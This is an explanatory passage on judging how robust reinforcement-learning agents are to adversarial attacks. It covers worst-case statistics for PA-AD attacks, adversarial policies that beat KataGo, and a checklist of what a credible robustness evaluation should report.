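Andam and colleagues compared five agents under 432 PA-AD attacks and found that the mean and median over attacks both ranked an agent with catastrophic failures above one without any. They recommend using the minimum, or the average over the most harmful few percent of attackers. That average depends on which attackers the evaluator includes, because adding useless ones raises it. The minimum never rises as the search grows, so it is the better estimate of the worst case.

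For each attack, though, the same researchers average only the middle half of the episodes. If an attack makes a robot fall over immediately in 20% of episodes and does nothing in the rest, the ordinary average, which is used to define the worst-case return, drops by about a fifth, while the average of the middle half hardly changes.

### A superhuman Go program

Skill at a task does not protect an agent from a well-chosen adversary. The program KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any person, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries that beat it in more than 97% of games (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). Like the opponents in the humanoid experiment, these adversaries use only legal moves and do not tamper with the victim's observations.

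The adversaries win by luring KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts learned to use it to beat such programs consistently, without a computer's help.

This adversary wins more than 97% of its games, so a stronger one could improve on it by less than three percentage points. The search therefore came close to the optimum, at least in win rate. Ordinary opponents who try to play well would probably not find the same weakness.

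The weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. Someone testing a hardened program therefore needs to search for a new adversary, because the old one is at best optimal against the old program.

### What a credible evaluation should report

A single score "under attack" gives a reader no way to judge whether the search failed. A credible evaluation should include:

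- The budget, the distance measure, and the scores with and without each attack in the task's own units. Percentages can flatter a poor agent. One of Li and colleagues' agents for Ant, which had trained only against strong adversaries, lost less than 4% under attack. But it kept only 1,648 points, while their SA-PPO agent lost more than half its score and kept 2,355.
- The number of adversaries for each attack, the settings and random seeds, the training steps, and the full spread of results. If 40 adversaries end near the same low score, the search is more convincing than if one in 200 gets there. At least one attack should be a strong step-by-step method, since Robust Sarsa so often finds what learned adversaries miss.
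- A rerun of the strongest adversary on fresh episodes, with an ordinary average and a standard error.
- The number of agents that the researchers trained and how they chose the one in the report.
- Scores at several budgets, up to one at which the agent fails. If no budget makes it fail, the attack is probably broken.
- The trained agent itself, in a form that others can run. Sun and colleagues found the weakness of the RADIAL-DQN agent because its creators had released it. Many older robot agents load only with their original code and an outdated simulator, as Andam and colleagues point out.
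- A lower bound on the return, from a certificate or the rules of the task, if one exists. Without one, the evaluator should present the lowest score found as an upper limit. For the ATLA agent on Ant, "at most 3,765" was correct in 2021 and remained correct after PA-AD reached 220, whereas "robust" did not.
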